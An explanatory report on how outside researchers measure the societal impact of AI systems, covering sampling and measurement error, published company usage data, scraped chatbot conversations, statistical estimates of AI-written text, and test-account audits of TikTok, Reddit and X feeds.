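# Measuring the societal impact of AI without the cooperation of the companies that deploy it

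## What can be measured about AI in use, and why outsiders need their own data

The societal impact of an AI system is the difference its use makes to its users and to everyone else. Researchers, regulators and journalists want to measure that impact for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, search engines that answer with AI-written text, and recommendation systems that select what people see on social media. The best records belong to the deploying company, which runs the product for its users. Its servers hold usage data, or telemetry: the conversations, clicks and times that the service records about its users. The company decides how much of this data to publish, so outsiders who want to check or extend the published figures need their own evidence.

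By 2024, researchers had documented many harms that chatbots could cause, but they had almost no way to find out which were occurring. Nicholas (2024) called this a "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. Companies have published a good deal more since then, but they still choose what to publish.

### Four meanings of impact

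The word "impact" covers at least four things, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Questions about voting asked of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 illustrate all four.

*Output* is what the system produces in reply to an input. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, tested chatbot output in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It rated 29 percent of the answers to its generic English prompts as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 percent as capable of misleading people in a way that could affect their ability to vote. Muse Spark, a Meta model, gave the wrong date for Election Day in two answers.

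*Exposure* is what people receive from AI in use. A wrong answer misleads voters only if some of them ask the question. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51 percent of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Only the company could make this count. Multiplying ISD's error rate by Anthropic's share would not give the proportion of conversations that mislead voters, because ISD's staff wrote the prompts, and real voters ask different questions and word them differently.

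*Use* is whether people rely on an answer, check it or ignore it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who had researched candidates with AI, felt "a bit lazy" about it and was unsure that everything was correct. The newsletter Anchor Change reported a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Asked why, 44 percent named summaries of news or political topics and 43 percent named fact-checking. Someone who uses a chatbot to check other sources is more exposed to its errors than someone who checks its answers elsewhere, but a transcript may look the same either way.

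*Effect* is what changes in people's lives or in society as a result, such as whether a person votes, for whom, and how much voters trust the count. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which none of the figures above measures. For example, a voter who got a wrong date from a chatbot might have found the same wrong date through a search engine, or might never have intended to vote.

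### What a model test leaves out

In a model test, a tester chooses inputs and records the outputs. The results don't show how often people send such inputs, what they do afterwards, or what they would have done without the system. NYU Center for Social Media & Politics' *Beyond Red Teaming* argues that red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a system into doing something it should not, shows how bad actors could use the system but not who uses it, for what, or with what results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues from 28 case studies that scores on benchmarks, the standard performance tests, are not enough on their own to measure a system's usefulness in deployment. It proposes following what happens to users over time.

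In early 2024 a group of election officials and researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong answers about voting, and Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Nicholas observes that nobody outside Google could judge whether this policy spared many people from misinformation or mainly cut them off from useful answers, because they didn't know how many people asked Gemini such questions.

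Deeper access to a model does not show outsiders how people use it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its words. White-box access opens the whole system, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor with full white-box access might work out why a model gives the wrong election date but would still not know how many voters had read it. That requires details of deployment, and Casper and colleagues note that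 lacking them hinders practical assessment of societal impact.

### Four statistical terms

Anyone who counts people or conversations starts from a *sampling frame*, the pool from which the sample comes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), for example, covers people who used one major chatbot between April and September 2024 and had at least five separate interactions with it. The researchers sampled country by country to compare regular users in different countries, and the frame suits that purpose. But it leaves out the large fraction of people who tried the chatbot a few times and stopped, so it cannot describe use as a whole.

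*Selection bias* is error that arises when the people or records observed differ from those not observed. In its June report on the economic use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Roughly 30 percent of the respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, against 4 percent of US workers. The sample is therefore badly skewed as a picture of the American workforce, but it reflects what people do with Claude much more closely, since computing makes up a comparable share of sessions. Whether a sample is biased depends on the population it is meant to represent. Researchers can correct for bias by weighting only on traits they have measured, which usually do not include willingness to take part in a study.

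*Prevalence* is the share of all users, conversations or texts in which something occurs. Policymakers need it because a harm's importance depends on how often it happens as well as on how bad it is. It is also easy to get wrong when the thing in question is rare, because of *measurement error*, the difference between the recorded value and the true one. Suppose that a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, detects a fraction *s* of the relevant conversations and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others. If the true prevalence is *p*, the classifier will report

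*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If 0.5 percent of conversations are of the kind being measured, and a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, the reported figure will be about 1.5 percent, three times the true one. A larger sample does not correct this error. Anthropic also reports that requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002 percent of conversations, or at most five in a sample of 250,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce 25 false positives in a sample that size. The figure is therefore good evidence that such requests are rare, but only weak evidence of their exact rate.

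### What companies publish about use

OpenAI and Anthropic both release regular figures on AI use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages on personal ChatGPT plans from July 2024 to September 2026. According to the documentation of the first version, OpenAI draws 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, sorts them with automatic classifiers so that no researcher reads them, and adds random noise to the totals to protect individual messages. The documentation is unusually open about method and reprints the instructions given to the classifiers. Readers can try those instructions on other text, but they cannot run them on the messages behind the published figures or draw a different sample.

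The choice of sample can change what usage data appear to show. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported from the October release that writing had lost much of its share and that coding help had fallen to 4.6 percent of requests. But the series excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the decline in coding may reflect programmers moving to Codex, and readers cannot tell from the published shares how many did so and how many stopped asking for coding help. The number of writing and coding requests could also have risen even as their shares fell.

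The published categories matter as much, because they are too broad for anyone to follow election questions or emotional conversations month by month from these files. A question about a polling place would most naturally fall into "Seeking information", which also covers recipes and products to buy. Talk about relationships goes into "Self-expression", along with greetings and role play. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* does cite a separate figure of 1.9 percent for relationships and personal reflection, from OpenAI's general study of 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers work in much finer detail, with 165 categories of work activity across nearly 100 countries.

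A one-week sample can also misrepresent use over a longer period. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's economic report covers the week from 5 to 12 February, which coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic 2026). When Anthropic moved to continuous sampling, it found that personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. It also found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Election questions presumably cluster in time too, and Anthropic's one-week sample predates the vote.

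Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions". It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, though Anthropic still collected the data.

### What an insider can do

A study of emotional use by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab illustrates the insider's advantage. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, requests for support or pet names, and ran them on more than 3 million conversations. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak with ChatGPT. When someone ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day, the team added them to a group of "power users" and followed their conversations from then on. It compared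 this group with a random sample of voice users. The team also collected 4,076 replies from the two groups through a pop-up survey and could link each reply to the user's account.

For the other half of the study, the team recruited 2,539 people and gave them specially configured ChatGPT accounts. It randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to daily tasks that were personal, practical or open. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and to answer questionnaires about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Only 981 of the 2,539 completed the trial.

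Most power users rarely or never showed the emotional signs. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An outsider who studied a few hundred randomly chosen users would probably find very few such people and might conclude that they do not exist.

In a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations from the platform, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often for voice as for text. In the trial, where participants did not choose their mode, the team found no clear evidence of such a difference among users. Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for emotional conversation choose voice, but a researcher with only the logs might have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

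Insiders' research also has limits. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT tended to socialise less by the end (a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in socialising), but they chose how long to use it, so the extra time may not have been the cause. On average, participants ended the month both less lonely and less sociable, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The classifiers handled only English, and the survey ran on the website although voice mode had at first been available only on phones. The team published its classifier prompts, so outsiders can apply them to conversations they obtain elsewhere, and a well-funded university could run a similar trial, but outsiders still cannot rank all users by activity and follow the heaviest for months.

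### From paired testers to closed interfaces

Investigators studied companies' behavior without access to their records long before chatbots existed. In the 1970s, the US government carried out national paired-tester studies of housing discrimination. A Black and a white tester with matching incomes and histories approached the same landlord or agent. A difference in treatment that recurred over many pairs was evidence of discrimination that a single applicant could not have noticed. In the 2010s, computer scientists took the same approach to online platforms. Latanya Sweeney, for example, searched for names more common among Black or white Americans and found in 2013 that advertisements suggesting an arrest record appeared more often beside the Black-identifying names.

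Much other research on social media depended on tools that the companies provided and could withdraw. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its programming interface in 2023. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to track public posts on its platforms. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch since then between the demand for independent evidence and the ways to get it. However, the EU's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a legal claim to some non-public data.

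### Why chatbots are harder to observe than feeds

After Twitter closed its interface, researchers could still collect some public posts with effort, but chatbot conversations leave no public trace. Volunteers can install a browser extension that records their chats, but the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics considers it nearly impossible to capture use on phones this way, especially iPhones. Even a complete transcript may not reveal the user's purpose. In Nicholas's example, a user who asks a chatbot for an email requesting an unpaid payment could be attempting fraud or handling an awkward exchange with an associate.

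Testing from outside is also harder. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks its words partly at random, so a tester has to repeat each question many times to estimate an error rate. The range of possible questions has no practical limit. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) used prompts that its researchers wrote from real people's situations, and it acknowledges that real users would phrase them differently. ChatGPT can also draw on memory of earlier conversations and on a user's standing instructions. A new test account has neither, so its answers may differ from those a long-time user would get.

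Companies change their AI products, sometimes without notice. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, as The Nightly mentions, and a study run that month would have described a system that no longer existed a few weeks later. A tester who sees an answer change may not be able to tell whether chance, memory or a new version caused it. Some testers seek more stable results by using the API, the programming interface that companies sell to developers, but a team that tested five models on election questions warned in the Las Vegas Sun that APIs do not always give the same answers as the chatbot websites.

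Outsiders therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each of which reaches some of the four things better than others:

| Kind of evidence | Output | Exposure | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping: automated collection of pages or outputs that a website shows to visitors | Yes, where public | Little | Partly, through AI-written text that people publish | No |
| Test accounts: accounts run by researchers to imitate users | Yes | No | No | No |
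| Data donation: users obtain their own records and give them to researchers | Yes, for donors | Yes, for donors | Partly; purpose often unclear | Not alone |
| Surveys | No | As people recall it | As people report it | Opinions about it |
| Browsing panels: people who let researchers record activity on a device | Rarely | Visits and times | Partly, through what people open next | Not alone |
| Trials and natural experiments | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, for the people and period studied |
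| Usage data from the company, given voluntarily or under law | Yes | Yes | Partly; little outside the product | Only with a suitable comparison |

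## Scraped pages and traces of AI in public text

Some AI output appears on public web pages, which researchers can scrape without the deploying company's help, although a website's terms or the law may restrict scraping. Search engines show AI-written summaries above their results, and researchers can use a script to submit a list of queries and save each summary with the links it cites. Because the researchers choose the queries, the saved pages are evidence only of what the system outputs, not of how people use it. Several chatbots let users share a conversation through a public link. On X, people ask the Grok chatbot questions in public threads, and *@GrokSet* (2026) collects 182,707 of these threads from March to October 2025.

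People also publish papers, press releases, reviews, complaints and code that they may have written with AI. These texts seldom carry a label, so researchers have to estimate how much of a collection AI helped to write.

### From a sampling frame to stored pages

Collecting web pages starts with a sampling frame, a list to draw the sample from. Nobody has a list of all web pages, so many researchers use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month and publishes an index of the pages in it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026.

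A simple random sample contains few pages from the best-connected sites. To compare those sites with obscure ones, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranked the domains in each of 71 snapshots by the links they receive from other important domains and divided them into six tiers. It included every domain in the top tier, sampled domains from the others, and then drew pages at random within each domain. It then weighted the results so that each tier counted in proportion to its number of pages.

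Next, a script fetches each page, separates the main text from menus and other boilerplate, and drops unsuitable pages. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of text, because detectors of AI writing are unreliable on short passages. Only 58 percent of Common Crawl's captures met their criteria. The length rule removes most individual posts, comments and reviews, and Common Crawl lacks pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, so their results do not cover social media.

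Finally, the researchers store the pages. Pew kept both the full code of each page and a plain-text version. A stored copy lets a team apply a better detector later, even if the live page has changed or been taken down.

Search tools can also shrink a sampling frame. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, returns at most 1,000 files per search. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used many differently worded queries to find code comments that credit AI, but the cap still applied to each query.

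### Conversations that users chose to share

The largest collection of shared links from several chatbots is ShareChat, which Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built from 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in each product's format for shared conversations. An automated browser opened every link, expanded hidden sections such as Claude's reasoning, and saved the messages along with any timestamps, model versions and citations on the page. Software then removed names, phone numbers and other personal details.

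A conversation could enter ShareChat only if the user created a link to it and the Internet Archive recorded it. Users probably share conversations that they find useful or at least not embarrassing. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05 percent in WildChat, a collection of logs from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Neither figure measures how common toxic messages are among ordinary users, because ShareChat's users chose what to share and WildChat's users knew that others would see their messages. ShareChat contains 102,740 conversations with ChatGPT and only 946 with Claude, and Yan and colleagues cannot tell how much of that imbalance comes from sharing habits and how much from their sampling.

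Comparing two such collections doesn't remove the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with WildChat and acknowledges that the differences between them reflect a mix of collection method, geography and model version. A complete crawl doesn't remove the problem either. For *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025), researchers gathered every ChatGPT link in GitHub's public issue threads from January 2023 to April 2024 and found 876 conversations. That is a full count of what developers shared there, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many conversations they didn't share.

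Shared links are better evidence of what the products display than of what people typically ask. Grok's answers in ShareChat cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times, which is some evidence of Grok's sources even if the questions are not typical.

### Mixtures of word distributions

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is AI-written without judging any single text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced the most widely used method in a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. The researchers take text that people wrote before ChatGPT and have an AI model produce comparable text. They count how often each word occurs in the two sets, which gives a human distribution *P* and an AI distribution *Q*. They then treat the collection as a mixture,

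(1 − *α*) × *P* + *α* × *Q*,

and find the value of *α*, the AI share, that makes the observed sentences most probable. Suppose that a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 percent of the sentences in the collection, that word alone points to an AI share of 25 percent. The method pools the evidence from many words. The 2024 study used only adjectives, which gave steadier results than other parts of speech.

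*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to text outside science. In 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, the estimated AI share reached 17.7 percent by August 2024. It reached 23.8 percent in press releases on the Newswire service and 13.7 percent in those of United Nations country teams. In job postings by small, young firms, it was 10 to 15 percent for some roles. For text from before ChatGPT, when the true share was close to zero, the same method gave about 1.5 percent for complaints and 2 to 3 percent for corporate press releases, errors too small to account for the later rise.

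The error can be much larger on other texts. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, a version of the method estimated an average AI share of 15 percent in human-written texts. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried the method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 on the preprint server arXiv. It attributed 13.1 percent of review papers to AI, against 1.9 percent of other papers. Because these papers predate ChatGPT, the method would overstate AI use in reviews without a correction.

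A baseline therefore has to resemble the texts under study. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests this by estimating the AI share for each country and field twice, once against a pooled baseline and once against that group's own earlier writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) takes word frequencies that an earlier team computed from computer science abstracts and applies them to peer reviews as well as papers. Reviewers use different words from authors, so its results for reviews deserve more caution.

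### Excess use of marker words

Mixture estimates are also uncertain because they depend on which models and prompts produced the AI-written comparison text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated AI shares of 35 and 18 percent. The paper's own method needs no AI-written sample and relies instead on 379 marker words, such as "delves", "potential" and "these", that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release.

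For each word, they fitted a straight line to the share of papers containing it from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025. The line predicted that 33 percent of biomedical abstracts would contain "these" in December 2025, but 50 percent did. If the prediction is right, AI had a part in at least the extra 17 percent. A tighter minimum is possible, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the predicted one, the AI share is at least

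(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25 percent.

Counting abstracts that contain a single marker word misses every AI-assisted abstract that lacks it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers containing any word from a larger set. They tried many sets and kept the one that gave the highest minimum estimate of AI use without too much statistical noise. Using 1.19 million open-access papers, they estimated that 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers were AI-assisted in December 2025. A full paper counts if any part of it was AI-assisted. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections.

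In a simulation, the procedure recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation supplied the frequency of each word in human writing, so it did not test the extended line, the weakest part of the method. The estimate also depends on how the words are chosen. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies the same estimator to Korean abstracts. The estimate for 2026 was 72 percent when the researchers chose the words on one half of the data and measured on the other, and 81 percent when they used the same half for both.

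Older versions of the method use the simple gap between observed and predicted frequency, which gives lower figures. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses this calculation and reports 15.3 percent of abstracts for 2024 and 26.9 percent for 2025. Engineers may use AI less than biomedical researchers, but part of the difference in figures comes from how they were calculated.

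Marker words also become less reliable over time. *Beyond Via* (2026) stresses that word preferences differ between models and prompts, and the Korean study found that its set of markers changed within a few years. Some authors now avoid words that readers associate with AI, while others pick them up from AI text, possibly even in speech. Holzwarth and colleagues think these changes are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing. They support this with a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70 percent of respondents used AI for help with writing. The survey makes a high figure plausible, but the prediction gets further from the data it is based on with each additional year.

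A levelling-off in detected AI text is hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues found that growth slowed sharply from late 2023, but they could not tell whether most willing users had already adopted AI or newer models' text had become harder to recognise.

### Correcting an imperfect detector

A detector labels individual texts as human or AI-written, and researchers then count the labels. Its *sensitivity* is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, they can recover the true share from the flagged share:

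true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose that a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12 percent of a collection. The corrected share is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 percent. If the specificity is really 0.90, the share falls to 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9 percent. At 0.88, human texts alone would produce all the flags, and the estimate would be zero.

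Texts from before ChatGPT help measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, because almost anything it flags in them is an error. Elazar and Antoniak used such papers to correct their mixture estimates, which put the AI-generated share at 28.2 percent of computer science review papers and 18.9 percent of other papers in 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector that had flagged none of the older papers, gave 43.3 and 23.3 percent. Both methods gave a higher share for reviews. arXiv stopped accepting unpublished computer science reviews in October 2025, citing AI-generated submissions. However, reviews are a minority of papers, and Elazar and Antoniak estimated that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one.

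The two studies of the whole web disagree far more. Both used an open version of Pangram on Common Crawl pages in the summer of 2026. Pew Research Center flagged 10 percent of English-language pages in July, without correcting for errors. Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors and arrived at 33 percent of English-only pages in August and 24 percent of pages in all languages.

Error correction alone probably does not explain the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.72 on one English benchmark. With those values, the formula raises Pew's figure only to about 13 percent. For the corrected figure to reach 33 percent, the detector would have to miss more than 70 percent of AI pages. The teams also set different thresholds for a flag, and Visokay and colleagues left out short pages. Their threshold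 wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of older English-only pages and 28.5 percent of older bilingual ones, so their statistical model had to make large corrections. They added a second detector for pages containing English, but its sensitivity and specificity on web pages summed to about 1, which puts the formula's denominator close to zero and means the flags barely distinguish AI pages from others.

Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the overall share. This range covers uncertainty within their model, and the disagreement with Pew suggests the real uncertainty is much wider. But both teams found a steep rise in AI text, and much more of it on .com sites than on government and university sites.

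The share of pages that show signs of AI also depends on their age. In Pew's July sample, 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed such signs. The figure is this high because it excludes the web's many older pages. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

### Traces in computer code

Code can be classified in the same way as prose. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) started with Python functions (small units of a program) that people had written, mostly in 2018. They asked one AI model to describe each function in English and another to write a new function from the description, then trained a classifier on the matched pairs. They applied it to functions from 80 million GitHub contributions, and it classified 30.1 percent of new US functions as AI-written by December 2024, compared with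 11.7 percent in China. Many Chinese programmers use a different site, Gitee, so the figure for China may be inaccurate.

Coding agents, which edit whole projects on a user's instructions, often leave traces such as settings files or a credit in the project's history. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports references to agent files in 12 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects. In 2,606 of these projects, the only trace in the files was an instruction not to publish the agent's files. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 percent of projects had some trace by mid-October 2025. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found adoption more than twice as high in a sample of new projects, with strong signs that the count still missed some use. Explicit traces are less ambiguous than a classifier's output, but developers can remove them,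 and code copied from a chatbot may leave none.

The main estimates measure different things, so they do not form a ranking:

| Study | Texts | Method | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | US financial complaints | Word mixture | 17.7% of text, August 2024 |
| Liang and colleagues | Newswire press releases | Word mixture | 23.8% of text, September 2024 |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US developers | Classifier | 30.1% of functions, December 2024 |
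| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science papers other than reviews | Word mixture, corrected | 18.9% of papers, 2025 |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers | Marker words | 89% of papers with some AI help, December 2025 |
| Pew Research Center | English web pages | Detector, uncorrected | 10% of pages, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages | Detectors, corrected | 24% of pages, August 2026 |

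### From AI text to impact

Most AI use never reaches a public page. Even in published work, a scientist who plans an experiment with AI but writes the paper alone leaves no marker words. The share of public pages with AI text is also a poor measure of how much AI text people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-connected tier of the web, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6 percent in the best-connected tier. If readers concentrate on well-connected sites, they read less AI text than the overall share of pages suggests.

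AI-written text is not in itself evidence of harm. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that in 2025, AI was used in 85 percent of papers from South Korea and 28 percent of those from the UK, which is consistent with researchers using it for help with a second language. The same tools can also insert invented references, which word counts do not detect. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text in complaints from areas with less formal education (19.9 percent compared with 17.4 percent). AI may have helped people there make their case, but checking this would require data on the outcomes of the complaints.

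Estimates for a collection are also a poor basis for judging one author, because a detector's average error rate cannot establish whether it is right about a particular text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI.

### Eleven months of a ranked feed

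Researchers can also study a recommendation system by collecting the same page repeatedly. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied r/popular, a feed on the discussion site Reddit that ranks posts in the same order for all visitors. From March 2022 to February 2023, they recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes, using Reddit's programming interface rather than scraping the web pages. They collected 134,661 posts and analysed a random sample of 10,000, which appeared in about 1.5 million observations.

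They then modelled which posts stayed near the top from one snapshot to the next. With the other measured factors held constant, a post with twice as many comments had 92 percent higher odds of remaining in the top 50, and one with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes had 161 percent higher odds. Posts with a larger share of toxic or removed comments were also more likely to remain, but this association was much smaller. Chan and colleagues could not rule out that Reddit's algorithm favoured such comments, but they had no direct evidence that it did.

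The researchers' models fell far short of reconstructing the algorithm. They explained only a modest part of which posts stayed in the top 50 and very little of whether posts rose or fell. In one result, doubling a post's score (its upvotes minus its downvotes) was associated with 48 percent lower odds of staying in the top 50. A popularity feed is unlikely to demote posts for being popular, and the researchers suspect a factor they did not measure, perhaps the strength of competing posts.

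Comments arrived much more slowly below rank 80, perhaps because people rarely scroll that far. But comments may also push a post up the ranking, and separating the two effects would take an experiment or an outside event that changed the ranking. Repeating the audit would now be harder, because Reddit restricted access to its API in 2023 and the archive that supplied the comments has closed. The design also depended on everyone seeing the same list. On a personalised feed, a single series of snapshots would record only what one account saw.

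## Test accounts and scripted conversations

To learn how a personalised feed differs between kinds of users, researchers can run a sock-puppet audit, in which they set up several test accounts whose differences they control and record what the system shows each one. To test chatbots, they use scripted conversations. They send prepared questions, or have another AI model play the user, and record the replies.

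Researchers choose the inputs for test accounts and scripted conversations, as they do when scraping search results, so both methods measure what a system can output and not what its users actually see. Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated accounts.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of advertising on TikTok shows how the steps fit together. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests. But the Act defines advertisements as content that someone pays the platform to promote, which excludes posts by influencers whom brands pay directly. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) asked in *The DSA's Blind Spot* whether TikTok matches either kind of advertising to minors' interests.

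They created four pairs of accounts. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, who shared a gender and a single interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The small age gap made it less likely that generational tastes would explain any difference. All the accounts connected through German internet addresses.

On the first day, software searched TikTok for each account's topic and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos. The accounts then browsed the main feed for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, with both members of each pair online at the same time. An AI model read each video's title and description, and the account engaged with videos that matched its interest and skipped the rest.

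Afterwards, another AI model used three frames from each video to classify it as a formal advertisement bought from TikTok, a commercial post that its creator had labelled, an unlabelled commercial post, or something else. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and each agreed with the model about the type roughly 90% of the time. The team dropped the politics accounts because their feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which the model often misclassified and people also found hard to classify.

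The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The team measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus that topic's share of the advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For formal advertisements to adults, the difference was 10 to 16 percentage points. The three minors received only 28 formal advertisements between them, too few for a firm conclusion, although Solarova and colleagues read the pattern as compliance with the Act. For commercial posts outside the Act's definition, the difference for minors was 84 to 93 points. For example, 136 of the 148 such posts shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 5 of the 89 shown to the other two minors.

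This is strong evidence that TikTok's feed matches commercial posts to a minor's interests. It isn't evidence that the feed singles out minors, because the adult accounts showed a difference of 60 to 87 points. It also doesn't show that brands aimed these posts at minors, since an account that keeps liking beauty videos will receive more of them, and many beauty videos promote something.

The significance tests also treat the 148 posts as independent observations, although they all depend on one account's history. The study had only one account for each combination of age and interest. All six accounts showed the same large effect, which is better evidence for the result than the significance tests.

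### What control accounts identify

A control account differs from a test account in one respect, so that researchers can attribute a difference in output to that respect. But even identical accounts receive different videos. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two new accounts with the same settings and behaviour, and compared the hashtags on their videos. On average, a video from one feed shared only 10 percent of its hashtags with a video from the other, compared with about 20 percent for videos within a single account's feed. Without such a baseline, a researcher who compared one young user with one older user could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of age.

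Behaviour is a further complication. If a 25-year-old test user likes gaming videos and a 55-year-old likes gardening videos, their feeds may differ because of age, behaviour or both. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separate the two by estimating

*E*[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − *E*[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*].

Here *Y* is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, and *E* is its average over many accounts. The two values of *s* describe what the platform can see about the user, such as an age of 55 or 25. The rule for behaviour, *π*, is the same on both sides.

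To hold the rule constant, the team wrote 14 personas that combined demographic traits with a political outlook, and created 80 accounts on X for each, 1,120 in all. For every post, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Within each persona, 20 accounts displayed the persona's details, and three other groups of 20 displayed a different age, gender or location. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, around the US presidential election, and recorded more than 200,000 post views.

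The displayed details made little difference on average across all the personas. Only 2 of 18 estimates were significant at the 5 percent level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at that level, about twice as many as expected by chance. Joint tests also suggested that the details had real effects, but in different directions for different personas, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues present this part as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

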